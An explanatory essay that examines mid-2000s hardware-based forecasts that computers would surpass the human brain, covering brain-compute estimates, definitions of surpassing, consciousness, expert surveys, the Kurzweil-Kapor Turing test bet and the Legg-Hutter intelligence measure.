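# Will computers surpass the human brain? The arguments of the mid-2000s and what later evidence shows

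## The claim and the argument behind it

In the mid-2000s, some engineers, inventors and futurologists argued that computers would match the human brain by about 2020 to 2030 and then surpass it. They reasoned mainly from hardware. They estimated how much computing the brain does, looked at how fast computing was getting cheaper, and worked out when an affordable machine could do as much. The best-known advocate was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built early machines that read print aloud and recognised speech.

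*Computers 'to match human brains by 2030'* (Connor, 2008) appeared in *The Independent* on 16 February 2008. It covered a talk that Kurzweil had given the day before in Boston, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Kurzweil forecast that artificial intelligence would match human intellect in the 2020s and then rapidly overtake it. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve at an ever faster pace because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Connor explained that computer chips had doubled in power every two years for half a century. Kurzweil expected the hardware for human-level intelligence to come from three-dimensional circuits built from molecules, and part of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods by examining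 and modelling its parts. He told the meeting that researchers had already simulated two dozen brain regions.

Connor opens the story by saying that the next half century will bring 32 times more technical progress than the entire 20th century. This is a mistake, because Kurzweil, as quoted later in the story, compared the next half century with the last half century. The figure of 32 is five doublings, one per decade. If the pace of progress did double every decade, the mistake would hardly matter, since the second half of any hundred years would contain about 97 per cent of the progress. However, there is no agreed unit for technical progress, and the forecast about brains does not depend on the figure.

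The date also changed as news outlets repeated the story. Briggs (2008), in *Machines 'to match man by 2029'*, covered the same meeting for BBC News and quoted Kurzweil as expecting both the hardware and the software by 2029. A day later, UPI's *Expert* (2008) retold the *Independent* story but gave the year as 2020, which in Kurzweil's own scheme is the date for cheap hardware alone.

Kurzweil was also one of 18 members of a committee that had just named 14 great engineering tasks for the century, including "Reverse-engineer the brain". According to the National Academy of Engineering's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008), the committee wanted to identify what needs doing "rather than focusing on predictions or gee-whiz gadgets". It therefore endorsed the task without endorsing Kurzweil's timetable.

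### Units and trends

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses that affect other cells, mostly through connections called synapses. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses per brain. In powers of ten, 100 trillion is 10^14, a one followed by fourteen zeros.

On the computer's side, the two quantities are storage and speed. Storage is measured in bits, each of which has one of two values, and eight bits make a byte. Speed is measured in operations, or elementary calculations, per second. Kurzweil uses "calculations per second" (cps), Moravec uses millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and later authors use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a step of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. It differs from an instruction, but forecasters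 who work to the nearest factor of ten mostly treat the units as interchangeable.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. According to Kurzweil in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Moore noted in the mid-1960s that the density of transistors on a chip was doubling every 12 months, and in the mid-1970s he revised this to about 24 months. The forecast about brains relies on a slightly different measure, price-performance, which is the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil plotted the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the 20th century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

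Anything that doubles at a fixed interval grows exponentially, and soon becomes larger than most people would expect. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by more than a million. If a personal computer performed 10^9 operations per second in 2005, which is roughly where Kurzweil started, personal computers would have to become ten million times faster to reach 10^16. That takes a little over 23 doublings, so they would reach the target in 2028 if speed doubled every year, or in about 2051 if it doubled every two years.

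By the same arithmetic, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date relatively little. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, correcting it delays the date by less than seven years with annual doubling, or about thirteen with doubling every two years. An advocate can therefore admit to considerable ignorance about neurons and still give a date within a few decades, provided that the doubling continues.

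### Who made the argument, and where

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS (10^14 operations per second) and 100 million megabytes of memory. He expected cheap machines of that capacity in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, but he saw no point in tying up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can. He thought human-like machines would make sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that sum became the usual yardstick.

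In the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He used estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in hardware to argue for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the 21st century, and he was still adding postscripts to the paper in 2008. Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Futurologists gave shorter versions in the press. Ian Pearson in Britain, for example, compared the brain with a PlayStation games console.

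The forecasters did not all start from the same numbers. Terrile (2005), in *Richard Terrile on Computation Speed*, told a Canadian conference audience that a laptop already computed at 7 per cent of the brain's speed and that a computer would be faster than the brain by 2020. By Kurzweil's figures from the same year, a personal computer had roughly one ten-millionth of the brain's capacity. These starting points differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, yet both men named 2020, so a shared date is weak evidence that forecasters had measured the same thing.

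Kurzweil made the argument to specialists as well as to the public. In the title of a July 2006 talk to the fellows of the main American society for artificial intelligence, he expressed confidence that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Kurzweil addressed the objection that exponential trends run out, as the growth of Australia's rabbit population did, and replied that the limits on computing are not very limiting.

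The subject also had a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. More than 800 people attended the fourth, held in New York in October 2009, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes (2009) reported that Kurzweil still expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, while others thought it would take another 40 to 100 years.

### The five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

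1. The capacity of a human brain has a meaningful value in computer units, operations per second and bits.
2. That value is about 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 bits.
3. If price trends continue, $1,000 will buy hardware of this capacity by about 2020.
4. The software that makes such hardware intelligent will follow about a decade later.
5. A machine that matches the brain will then pass it, because hardware keeps improving and machines can share what they know.

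The opening premise concerns the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic a brain's behaviour, given efficient programs. Moravec's estimate of that computer's size is separate from his rating of how well people do general-purpose calculation, which he put at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, slower than any pocket calculator. From here on, "brain equivalence" is used in this sense of mimicry, for the claim that a machine with a stated speed and memory has the capacity of a human brain. The claim assumes that a computer of some finite size could mimic a brain's behaviour at all, as Moravec and Kurzweil both believed.

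The estimates depend on how closely the machine must imitate the brain. A functional estimate covers only what it takes to match the brain's performance by any method. Kurzweil's figures of 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 bits of memory are of this kind. A structural estimate counts the brain's parts and what each of them does or stores. Kurzweil's structural estimate was 10^19 operations per second and 10^18 bits, a thousand times more computing and a hundred thousand times more memory. His functional estimate was a hundred times higher than Moravec's for operations per second, but about eighty times lower for memory.

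Kurzweil's date of 2020 for the hardware has a more complicated origin than press reports conveyed. His chart of ordinary personal computers reached 10^16 operations per second in 2025. Even that required a doubling roughly every ten months, a rate he assumed because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking as it had through the 20th century. He gave the earlier date of "around 2020" (page 126) for two further reasons. He thought chips designed for a single repetitive kind of calculation could raise price-performance a thousandfold and save about eight years. By his estimate, at least 99 per cent of the Internet's computing capacity also lay idle, and machines that borrowed it could gain another factor of a hundred or a thousand. A fair test of the price trend by itself should therefore use 2025. For memory he relied on the chip industry's road map, which projected that $1,000 would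 buy 10^13 bits by about 2018.

Kurzweil did not expect Moore's law to sustain the trend indefinitely. In the Scientific American article, he predicted that it would end around 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and that stacked circuits, carbon nanotubes or molecular computing would follow. In a talk printed late in 2007, Kurzweil (2007) described three-dimensional molecular computing as a mainstream view among engineers and said that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the next year. His hardware forecast therefore also depended on a replacement for the flat silicon chip being ready at about the time that chip stopped improving.

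Critics have often objected that a fast computer is not a mind, and Kurzweil agreed. He wrote that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" (pages 145–146) and called the software of intelligence even more critical. He had made the same concession in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, and in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he remarked that the controversy had moved on to the algorithms. The argument should be judged with this qualification, which makes it depend largely on whether the extra decade allowed for software is enough.

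Better programming tools could not account for that decade. In the Edge piece, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, or roughly triples in ten. He relied instead on the brain as the model. Scanners would image it in ever finer detail, researchers would turn the data into working simulations region by region, and engineers would extract the methods. Academic critics disputed that understanding would keep pace with the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, identifies a simpler gap. Kurzweil argued that software would develop fast, but he did not measure its progress in years or compare it with that of hardware, so it is unclear why it should arrive on time. The blog post *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), written as the Boston meeting closed,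 accepted the goal without fixing a date, judging success highly likely within the century.

Moravec's version of the argument does not depend on brain scanning, but it relies even more heavily on the link between hardware and performance. He held that programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. In computer vision, for example, he said that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS enough to follow a road. He added that as machines grew more powerful, programs would learn more of their content from examples and programmers would write less of it by hand.

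Kurzweil's full timetable in the 2005 book runs well beyond the match with a single brain.

| Date | What Kurzweil expected | Page |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | A supercomputer reaches the brain's capacity | 25 |
| About 2020 | $1,000 buys the same capacity | 126 |
| Mid-2020s | Effective software models of human intelligence | 25 |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | 200 |
| Early 2030s | One year's new computing hardware equals all living human brains | 135 |
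| 2045 | The singularity, a profound and disruptive change in human capability | 136 |

The last date, 2045, comes from a short calculation. Ten billion people at 10^16 operations per second each make 10^26 for the whole species. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about $10^12 a year on computing. A year's spending would therefore buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts found no reason why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion when the machines of the early 2030s would already equal humanity's capacity. The year 2045 is best read as a date by which Kurzweil thought the change would be beyond dispute.

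Kurzweil argued that machines would go on to surpass the brain after matching it, partly because they can share knowledge. His favourite example was learning French. A person who has learned it cannot copy the knowledge into someone else's head, but a machine can pass on what it has learned to billions of others. Moravec had already made the same observation about speech-recognition programs, which took months or years to train but reached every customer already trained. Kurzweil also expected hardware to keep getting cheaper. He projected that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a thousand brains by 2030, although his figure for the early 2030s without special chips and borrowed Internet capacity was 10^17 operations per second, equivalent to only ten brains.

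AI Impacts objects that some advantages over people do not amount to an advantage overall. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the machine has matched. In remarks at the Boston meeting that Connor quoted, Kurzweil said a machine would overtake people once it matched "the range and subtlety of human intelligence". With perfect copying and more speed, such a machine would be ahead. But a machine that has matched only the brain's operations per second may still be unable to do most of what a person does, and extra speed alone will not give it the missing abilities.

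## What "surpass the human brain" could mean

Kurzweil's timetable uses more than one idea of what it takes to match a brain. His date of 2020 concerns operations per second, while his date of 2029 concerns conversation. A machine could surpass the brain in at least five senses:

- Speed: it performs more operations per second than a brain does.
- Storage: it holds more bits than a brain does.
- A single task: it gets better results than people at some stated task, such as chess.
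- General ability: it does at least as well as people at all, or nearly all, of the tasks that people do.
- Mind: it is conscious, which means that it has experiences, as a person does who sees red or feels pain.

A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, but it can do little else, and its speed and memory are tiny beside any estimate of the brain's. Whether computers surpass the brain in storage depends on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Kurzweil's functional estimate of 10^13 bits is 1.25 terabytes (trillion bytes), which fits on a single modern hard disk. His structural estimate of 10^18 bits would fill 12,500 disks of ten terabytes each. An archive of that size would reach both figures, but it would compute nothing because disks only store data.

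Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, surpassed people at a single task when even the largest supercomputers fell short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. It had no general ability. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

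General ability includes the single tasks, but otherwise none of the five senses implies another. An efficient program, for example, might reach general ability with fewer operations than a brain uses. General ability also has to be measured against a human standard, and writers choose very different ones. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good chose a standard near the top, defining an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers 2010, *The Singularity*). A machine could do better than the average adult at everything and still not meet that definition.

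### Comparing instructions with nerve impulses

Comparing the speed of a brain and a computer requires a unit that suits both, and a widely reported comparison shows how hard it is to find one. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that in 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, and that this capacity had grown by 58 per cent a year. To put the total in perspective, they called it "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain per second.

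On his website, Hilbert equates the computers' total with the maximum nerve impulses of 64 people, which works out to 10^17 impulses per second for each brain. With 100 billion neurons per brain, each neuron would have to fire a million times per second, far more often than neurons can. The figure is more plausible as a count of impulses arriving at synapses. Spread over 10^14 synapses, it comes to 1,000 arrivals per second at each, which is close to the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire. The figure is an upper limit, because neurons throughout a working brain do not all fire at that rate.

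Instructions and impulses are both brief, separate events that occur in huge numbers as a system processes information, but they have little else in common. An instruction may add two long numbers or fetch something from memory, depending on the program. An impulse is an all-or-nothing pulse whose effect depends on which synapses it reaches and how strong they are at that moment. A programmer might simulate the arrival of one impulse with a single addition or with thousands of steps that model the synapse's chemistry. Comparing the two totals therefore requires deciding how many instructions to count for each impulse. By setting the totals side by side, Hilbert and López in effect counted one impulse as one instruction, without giving a reason.

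Merkle (1989), in *Brain limits*, had already written that neither MIPS nor megaflops (millions of floating-point operations per second) seemed quite appropriate for the brain, and suggested counting synapse operations instead. That leaves open how to convert synapse operations into computer operations. Hilbert and López (2012) later explained that the right unit depends on the researcher's question. They asked how the world's capacity had changed over two decades. Instructions per second work well enough for measuring growth, but much less well for comparing computers with brains.

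Many readers saw a shortened version of the comparison. USC Today, the news service of Hilbert's university, left out the word "maximum" and compared the computers with the impulses of a single brain. The headline of Timmer's *World's Total CPU Power* equated that power with "One Human Brain". Popular Science's headline, *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain*, compared storage instead of speed. Hilbert and López had compared the world's stored data with the capacity of the DNA in one person's body and had made no claim about how much a brain stores.

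The total also covers machines that never worked together. According to Popular Science, calculators did 41 per cent of the world's computing in 1986, and video game hardware did 25 per cent in 2007. Adding up the speeds of such devices does not produce any ability that the separate machines lack. In an interview for Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, Hilbert said he did not want to imply that a computer with that many instructions is as smart as a brain, "not at all". He expected the world's computers to match all human brains combined by the end of the century, but by his own figures of 58 per cent growth and 10^17 impulses per brain, they would do so in the late 2040s.

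### Whether a machine could be conscious

In June 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, dates the start of the singularity to shortly after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. It also presents the idea of a conscious machine as central to every version of the singularity. These are separate claims. The argument from hardware concerns speed and then general ability, and none of its five premises mentions consciousness.

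In the same issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) explained in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* why consciousness does not follow from activity or ability. They noted that consciousness fades at the start of deep sleep, although neurons in the relevant parts of the brain keep firing about as fast as in quiet wakefulness. The cerebellum contains more neurons than any other part of the brain, yet widespread damage to it does not affect consciousness. A count of neurons or impulses therefore cannot show whether a system is conscious. Ability cannot show this either. A patient known as H.M. remained conscious after surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new long-term memories, and people who dream are conscious although they are almost cut off from the world.

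Koch and Tononi proposed that consciousness depends on integrated information. In their theory, a conscious system has many possible states and cannot be divided into independent parts without losing something. To illustrate the first condition, they compared a person watching a screen with a photodiode, a light sensor that registers only "on" or "off". When the screen goes dark, the photodiode enters one of two states, which is one bit of information, while the person rules out countless other things the screen might have shown. A camera with a million such sensors can record 2^1,000,000 different patterns, but each sensor works independently, so they considered the camera no more conscious than one photodiode. They called the measure of integrated information Φ (phi) and held that people have a higher level of consciousness than a tree frog or a supercomputer.

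They also proposed a practical test, in which a machine describes what is happening in a picture. Their example was a film still of a liquor store robbery. To pass, a machine would have to describe any scene as well as a person could, and in 2008 no program came close. But the test measures performance, while Φ depends on how a system's parts interact. A program that described scenes well but ran on hardware with little integration would pass the test and still lack consciousness, according to the theory behind it. Current AI systems can describe photographs fluently, so this case is no longer far-fetched.

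The philosopher John Searle had raised a broader doubt in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, following written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese without knowing the language. He concluded that a computer could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) observe in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the argument sets no limit on what machines can do. Someone who accepts it can still believe that computers will surpass people in general ability without ever having minds.

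### How the question affects the forecast

The definition matters for an often-quoted poll from July 2006. Participants at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched the field, answered the question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), 41 per cent chose "More than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "Never", leaving 18 per cent for all earlier dates.

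"Every aspect" is a very high standard, and some respondents may have thought it included consciousness. If so, they could have answered "Never" while expecting machines to do all useful work within their lifetimes. There is no record of how many people took part, and many were probably students. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought at the same conference that human-level AI was likely, though not assured, by 2056.

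William Bainbridge's 2005 survey used a more practical wording, asking when people would have enough computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* gives the median answer as 2085. This wording doesn't require anyone to have built the machine, so the date should be earlier than that of a working system. The question did not define "functionally equivalent". The 26 respondents had contributed to reports on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and few worked on AI.

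*IEEE Spectrum* did better in 2008 by summarizing experts' views on the singularity and machine consciousness in separate entries. Douglas Hofstadter, who models mental processes on computers, put the singularity "someday in the distant future" and answered "Yes" on machine consciousness. He also expected Moore's law to last 20 more years. A single question about surpassing the brain would have hidden these differences. But the experts were hand-picked, and the magazine also sorted people into camps in a chart called "Who's Who in the Singularity". Bostrom complained that the chart listed him as a true believer who expected the singularity within 30 years, although it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

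In 2017 the magazine returned to the subject and asked technologists when computers would be as capable as human brains. Their answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017). Some of that spread must reflect real disagreement about technology, but it is unclear how much, because "as capable" can refer to speed, to a range of tasks or to everything a brain does.

These polls questioned different people in different years, so they cannot isolate the effect of wording. A panel that answers several questions at once gives better evidence. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out, artificial general intelligence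 (AGI) had to meet two conditions:

- A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

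The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, but journalists can easily leave out that condition and write "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the medians gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance passes 50 per cent only in the later 2050s.

In the same survey, the experts also forecast when an AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median date was 2030. When the question covered nearly all non-physical work instead, their date was twenty years later.

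The AGI question is awkward because it asks what other panelists will agree on. A forecaster who thinks that AGI will arrive in 2040 but that experts will argue about it for ten years should answer 2050. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out a related problem in an earlier survey of the panel, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios at the end of 2030. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of a scenario may expect nearly everyone to choose it if it happens, so the percentage they give can't be read as the scenario's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

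Long definitions also have faults. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for including robotics but not requiring long independent projects or new scientific insights. A system might therefore fail the definition despite being able to do any remote office job, or pass it without being able to do most remote jobs.

### Forecasts that come with a test

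In 2002, Kurzweil made a forecast with much clearer terms, betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 wager was the first on Long Bets, a project that keeps the terms of long-range predictions public. As Wired explained, people tend to remember only the few forecasts that come true.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules for a much harder test than a casual chat. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, without knowing which is which. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

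The rules also define terms that could later be disputed. A "Human" must have no machine or genetic enhancement beyond what existed in 2001. A "Computer" may simulate biological neurons but may not contain them. A committee of three settles the details, with one member for each side and a third from the middle ground. Each session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

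In 2014, the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chat program called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and did not claim the money from his bet with Kapor. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. By September 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030.

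The bet concerns a single task, conversation, which Turing chose as a sign of general ability. The bet can show that a machine has matched people but not that it has surpassed them, because to pass, the machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. Solving hard equations instantly, for example, would reveal that it was a machine.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure with no such upper limit. In their 2007 paper they defined intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. Their formula turns this into a number:

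Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. An agent's intelligence is therefore its expected success across all the environments in E, with simpler ones counting more.

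Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue has very low intelligence by this measure. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which the formula weights lightly, and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that only records which actions brought rewards would score higher. The formula does not include how many operations an agent performs, how many bits it stores, or whether it is conscious.

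Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one. Some of those might run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Finding a short program therefore gives only an upper limit on K. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, and then testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this was not straightforward. Without an exact score for a human, the formula cannot give a precise point at which a machine surpasses one.

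The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justified it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights decide the ranking, and if complex environments counted for more, a specialist that did well in a few of them could outrank a simple all-rounder.

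Even a forecast with a date is hard to grade if its terms are loose, as the record of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* shows. Armstrong and colleagues split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. They allowed some leeway and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments:

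| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

True and weakly true verdicts total 42 per cent. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94 per cent), or 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Dividing the book into different numbers of predictions may explain part of the gap, but hardly a score twice as high. The independent grading is weakened by its reliance on one volunteer, who assessed all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the verdicts. Armstrong and colleagues still thought 42 per cent impressive for such specific predictions. They took it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential trends and advised readers to trust that model more than his personal judgement.

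One statement they cite as specific is that by 2009 people would be harvesting unused computing power on the Internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. An assessor can check whether people were pooling idle computers by then, but must decide how many operations per second a brain performs before grading the rest of the statement.

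## How many operations per second a brain performs

No instrument can measure how many operations per second a brain performs, so every published figure comes from a calculation. Moravec estimated 10^14 and Kurzweil 10^16, while other estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28. The estimates differ this much partly because forecasters disagree about the brain and partly because they are answering different questions.

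### What the figure measures

All of these figures are open to the objection that brains do not carry out operations in the computer's sense. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes, brains do no arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any figure has to be a translation of brain activity into computer operations. The translation is hard because the timing of signals, a cell's chemical surroundings and chance can all affect what a neuron does.

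Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, avoids the objection in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a machine to perform cognitive tasks as well as a brain does. The answer does not depend on whether the brain does anything resembling such operations.

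This reply gives the argument's first premise a clear meaning, but the figure has no single correct value. An efficient program needs fewer operations than an inefficient one, and a machine with an absurdly large memory could look up most of its answers and calculate very little. Carlsmith therefore assumes that memory and communication are adequate but not unrealistically abundant, and he does not present any figure as uniquely equivalent to the brain. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, he assumes that a powerful enough computer could do every cognitive task a brain can.

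### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its structure and function are better understood than those of most nerve tissue, and robot vision programs do similar work. Moravec reasoned in four steps.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
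2. The retina processes about ten images a second, or ten million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

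The first three steps assume that the vision programs do the same job as the retina. Moravec had long experience with such programs, so his figure of 100 instructions was an informed estimate of what they needed. But the retina may do more than find edges in video. Researchers have since modeled retinal neurons with deep neural networks, which are programs that pass data through many layers of simple units and learn from examples. Some estimates based on these models are higher, although Carlsmith considered them very weak evidence.

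The fourth step assumes that computation is proportional to volume. By Moravec's own estimates, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million), a much smaller ratio than the one he got from volume. Kurzweil repeated the derivation in 2005 using weight instead of volume. He described a retina two centimetres wide and half a millimetre thick, but counted only the fifth of its depth that processes the image. His result was close to Moravec's, but including the full depth would have reduced it to about a fifth.

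| Basis of comparison | Brain relative to retina | Instructions per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Weight, using the retina's full depth | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Weight, using only the image-processing layer | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Volume, as Moravec gave it | 100,000 | 10^14 |

Merkle also scaled up from the retina, in 1989, and his range of 10^12 to 10^14 includes all the estimates in the table. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, lists his range in a survey of earlier estimates. One argument for scaling by volume is that a neuron with more connections takes up more room, but long fibres that only carry signals between regions also take up room.

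The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Moravec described its function as straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries, which made it convenient to study. Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates of this kind, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

Moravec knew that his total was too small for a cell-by-cell simulation. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000, only one for each of the 1,000 finely timed pulses it can produce in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of a thousand neurons, using a million instructions per second for each group. His figure therefore depends on programmers finding equally good shortcuts for the whole brain, including the parts that handle language and planning, for which they had no working program to measure.

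Moravec checked his estimate against one task other than vision, which was chess. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips evaluated moves at a speed he equated with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) reconciled the two facts by assuming that Kasparov can apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and that hardly anyone else can.

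This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The same page attributes the progress of chess machines both to a handful of good ideas and to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. With better ideas, a slower machine could have reached Kasparov's level, and the check would have produced a different number for the same brain.

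### Kurzweil's two figures

Kurzweil's functional estimate in his 2005 book combines three comparisons. The first, Moravec's estimate based on the retina, gives about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. The second uses work by Lloyd Watts, who built working models of parts of the auditory system and estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand and again reached 10^14. The third uses a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for 100 billion neurons.

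He then raised the figure to 10^16 to be cautious. He thought the agreement between the three results supported the method. However, all three extrapolate from a region concerned with sensing or movement, on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron, so they would agree just as well if reasoning and language needed far more.

The number of operations needed to simulate a neuron also depends on what the modeller leaves out. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes another simulation of the cerebellum, with 244,000 small granule cells and 16 large Purkinje cells, each divided into 4,500 parts. A 128-processor computer took two and a half hours to simulate two seconds of activity. At the machine's nominal speed, running the model in real time would take about 1.4 billion operations per second for each neuron, more than 100,000 times the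 figure Kurzweil used for the cerebellum.

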